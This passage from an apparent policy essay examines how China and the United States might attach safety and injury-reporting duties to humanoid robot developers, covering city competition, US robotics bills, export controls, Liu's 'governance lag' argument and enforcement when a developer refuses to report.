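Companies do have a good claim to some of these seats, because a committee without robot engineers would probably write worse rules. Few officials know that cutting a humanoid's power may drop it onto a patient, or how much a control policy can change after retraining. The members' interests also differ. China Southern Power Grid, for example, is more likely to buy humanoids than to sell them. The committee could let the companies' engineers decide how to measure grip force, and let members with nothing to sell decide which injuries a maker must report.

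The committee has a working group on safety, and its plans may eventually extend to the data centres. A manager at the committee's secretariat told 杨 (2026) about a safety framework that covers robots from development and training to retirement. In July 2026 the committee was still presenting the framework as research in progress.

### Can the ministries bind the cities?

Cities that compete for robot companies have a reason to keep their conditions light. According to China Policy's *Shenzhen’s policy incentives for embodied intelligence robots*, Beijing and Shanghai have both courted companies based in Shenzhen's Nanshan district.

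The bargaining rule for public data centres, $V_{\text{public}} - c \ge V_{\text{alt}}$, shows how this competition limits a city. Suppose another city offers an identical station without duties, and moving there would cost the developer $m$. The alternative is then worth $V_{\text{public}} - m$, so the developer accepts duties that cost it $c$ only if

$$c \le m$$

The first city can impose only conditions that the developer would find less burdensome than moving. That may not allow for much, because many robot companies already have branches in several cities and have little money to spare. MERICS, in *Embodied AI: China's ambitious path to transform its robotics industry*, cites an official count of about 150 companies making humanoids and describes a price war among them.

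A national rule would change this calculation, because if every publicly funded centre had the same reporting duty, a developer could not avoid it by moving to another Chinese city, though it could still use private data. Ministries can give local governments orders of this kind, and so far they have used this power to speed up deployment. Tian (2026) reports in *From dance to factory floor* that the June 2026 programme for training robots in real workplaces requires local governments and state firms to test and deploy robots within the year.

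Chinese authorities will soon have another opportunity to set conditions. In August 2026 a spokesperson for the state planning agency warned against a herd-like rush into robotics and said the agency would build a system for collecting high-quality data from real robots, according to Global Times' *China requires robotics industry development to suit local conditions* (2026). The agency could put a reporting duty into the system's first contracts, before any centre has customers who might leave because of it.

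China could separate promotion from enforcement without creating a new agency. The industry ministry could keep promoting robots, while injury reports went directly to the emergency management ministry and to the market regulator, which deals with unsafe products. The two agencies receiving the reports would need engineers who could read a robot's logs.

### What American bills and the import proclamation cover

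The American government runs few places where robots learn, so it has little access to withhold. Its recent proposals concern competitiveness and foreign suppliers.

Three members of Congress introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Commission on Robotics Act* (2026) in February. It would create a commission of 18 experts to study competitiveness, supply chains and national security, and to report within two years. The word "safety" does not appear in the bill, though one clause would let the commission consider any other matter it thought appropriate. The commission could accept donated services and equipment, but not money. It would have no power over developers and would close 18 months after its final report. A companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *National Commission on Robotics Act* (2026), adds economics and trade to the qualifications members could have, but does not add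 safety to the topics the commission would study.

The bill's supporters have shown concern for safety. The House sponsors belong to the Congressional Robotics Caucus, whose goals, according to DLA Piper (2025), include identifying safety concerns and worker protections. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Jay Obernolte*, one of these sponsors called the National Institute of Standards and Technology critical to developing safety standards. But the institute cannot make robot companies follow the standards it writes.

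Other measures deal with where robots come from. Demaitre (2026), in *Bills introduced to strengthen U.S. robotics competitiveness, humanoid security*, describes a Senate bill that would stop federal agencies from buying AI-equipped humanoids from certain foreign entities. The GUARD Act, introduced in the House in June, would have security agencies review humanoids and four-legged robots from China and other countries that Washington treats as adversaries. IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security fears* (2026) reports that any product not reviewed within a year would automatically face restrictions. The GUARD Act is also partly about protecting American companies. Ripon Advance's *GUARD Act offered by Moolenaar, Obernolte targets robot imports* (2026) quotes its sponsor accusing Chinese makers of flooding the market with artificially cheap machines.

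President Trump's proclamation of 28 October 2026 comes closest to mentioning safety conditions. It warns that components from some foreign entities carry security and safety risks (Stan, 2026, *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says*). It orders trade talks, with an update due within 180 days (by late April 2027). If the talks fail, the president may impose tariffs, quotas or fees, or start a programme to encourage investment in American production.

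None of these measures would require developers to test robots for accidents or report injuries. The investment programme could do so if an agency attached safety duties to the money, as NIH does with its grants. The United States imports most types of robot, so it could also demand safety evidence at the border, but that would not cover American makers. A rule for all makers would need new legislation or an order like the one for car crashes.

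### Rivalry between countries

A developer can also move to another country, much as Uber moved its self-driving car tests from California to Arizona. Moving robots and operators abroad is expensive, but sending the data they record costs almost nothing. A company could record patients being lifted in Shenzhen, train its model in Singapore and sell the robot in Germany, and no single funder would see the whole process.

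Governments may therefore keep the duties they impose light for fear of losing companies to a rival. But not every duty will necessarily drive companies away. Developers also choose a location for its customers, suppliers and subsidies, and the Nanshan companies reportedly said they would decide according to their own needs and each region's advantages. Compared with those considerations, a duty to report injuries is a minor burden, though a long approval process might not be.

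Export controls can slow the spread of technology, but they are a poor way to attach safety duties to it. China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. If the controls applied to robot datasets at all, RoboMIND would probably be exempt. Even if a technology needed an export licence, the licence would not by itself oblige a foreign developer to report an injury.

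Rival countries cooperate on standards. The ISO draft on humanoid datasets began largely as a Chinese project, but other countries' national standards bodies can comment and vote on it. If these bodies agreed on what counts as a drop or a recovery, a German hospital could understand a Chinese centre's records. A developer could also meet the requirement once for several markets, which would give it less reason to seek the country with the lightest rules. ISO cannot inspect a robot or fine its maker, so a government or buyer still has to write the standard into a law or contract.

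### Liu's argument about slow governance

Even a government that wants to act may be too slow. Shaoshan Liu argues in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026) that robots may spread faster than public institutions can see what is happening and respond. Liu accepts that job losses may do more direct harm, but calls governance lag the central risk because it determines whether anyone notices and limits the other harms before they become entrenched.

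He divides the lag into three parts. Observational lag is the time before officials can see where robots work and which tasks they have taken over. If a warehouse kept all its workers but cut their hours after robots took over the carrying, employment figures would not show the change. Institutional lag is the delay between a confirmed warning and a response such as an enforceable duty or a formal review; a public statement does not count. Distributive lag is the delay before help reaches workers or regions that have lost income.

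Liu proposes a remedy for each stage:

- Large users of robots would report regularly on where the machines work and how jobs have changed.
- Each company in the chain, from the maker of the model to the final user, would answer for the decisions it controlled.
- Certain changes would trigger a review automatically.
- Funds set up in advance would support affected workers.

In Liu's warehouse example, a review might begin if robots' operating hours rose by more than 20 percent in a year while workers' hours on the same tasks fell by more than 10 percent. A rise in robot hours from 100,000 to 125,000 (25 percent) and a fall in workers' hours from 50,000 to 44,000 (12 percent) would meet both thresholds. He says the thresholds are illustrative and that nobody has validated them.

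There is little evidence that governance lag is the biggest risk. Liu acknowledges that direct data on how widely general-purpose robots are used is scarce, and he does not compare governance lag with other risks. His historical examples, late Tsarist Russia and Weimar Germany, show that weak institutions can make an economic shock worse, but he does not offer them as predictions. The more modest claim, that officials cannot respond to problems they don't know about, is hard to dispute.

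Public data centres could shorten the observational lag. If their bookings for patient lifting tripled in a year, a health ministry could start preparing its hospitals. But centre staff cannot observe what happens after a robot is sold. Liu would attach reporting duties mainly to market access and to the country where the robot works, since its suppliers may be anywhere. On that view, data centres are useful for early warning, but the main controls should be applied elsewhere.

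His argument also implies that governments should hire people before they need them. If each of China's 70 centres filed five incident reports a week, and an engineer spent two hours on each report, reading them would take 700 hours a week, the work of about 18 full-time engineers. Investigating the serious incidents would take more staff. A city with one robot specialist could receive every report on time but lack the staff to learn from them.

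### When a developer refuses to report

Suppose a developer signed an agreement with a city's data centre two years ago and received recordings of volunteers being lifted. It promised to report any injury caused by a robot it trained on the recordings. It has not used the centre since. Now one of its robots breaks a care-home resident's wrist. The developer refuses to file a report, but the home tells the city.

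The city can refuse the developer's next grant and stop buying its robots, but it can't withhold a grant it has already paid. It can also sue for breach of contract. Since the city will have lost hardly any money, the agreement should set a fixed penalty, though a Chinese court can reduce one that far exceeds the loss. An order to hand over the robot's logs would be more useful than the money. The agreement also needs to say that the reporting duty lasts as long as anyone uses a robot trained on the recordings. Otherwise, the developer may argue that its duty ended when its access did.

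The data centre can revoke the developer's permission and demand that it delete the recordings, but this does not make the robot any safer, because the model has already learned from them. The centre can do more good by checking its own copies of those recordings for the movement that broke the wrist and warning everyone else who has them. It knows which recordings the developer received, so it can do this without the developer's cooperation.

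A standards body cannot force the developer to report. If a standard requires incident reporting, the organisation that certified the robot may be able to withdraw its certificate if the developer does not report, which would matter if hospitals bought only certified machines. Beijing Daily reports that China's standards committee led the creation of the national identity platform, so the committee could also help investigators find other robots of the same model. It might hesitate if the developer's founder were one of its vice-chairs.

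Only a safety regulator with the right legal powers can demand the logs, inspect the robot and stop its use even if the developer signed no agreement. Those powers would still apply if the developer had trained the robot on openly downloadable data, in which case neither the city nor the centre would have a reporting agreement to enforce. But the regulator may never hear of a broken wrist unless someone reports it, so the city should pass on what the home told it. If the home is in another country, the city should send that country's regulator the list of recordings the developer received.
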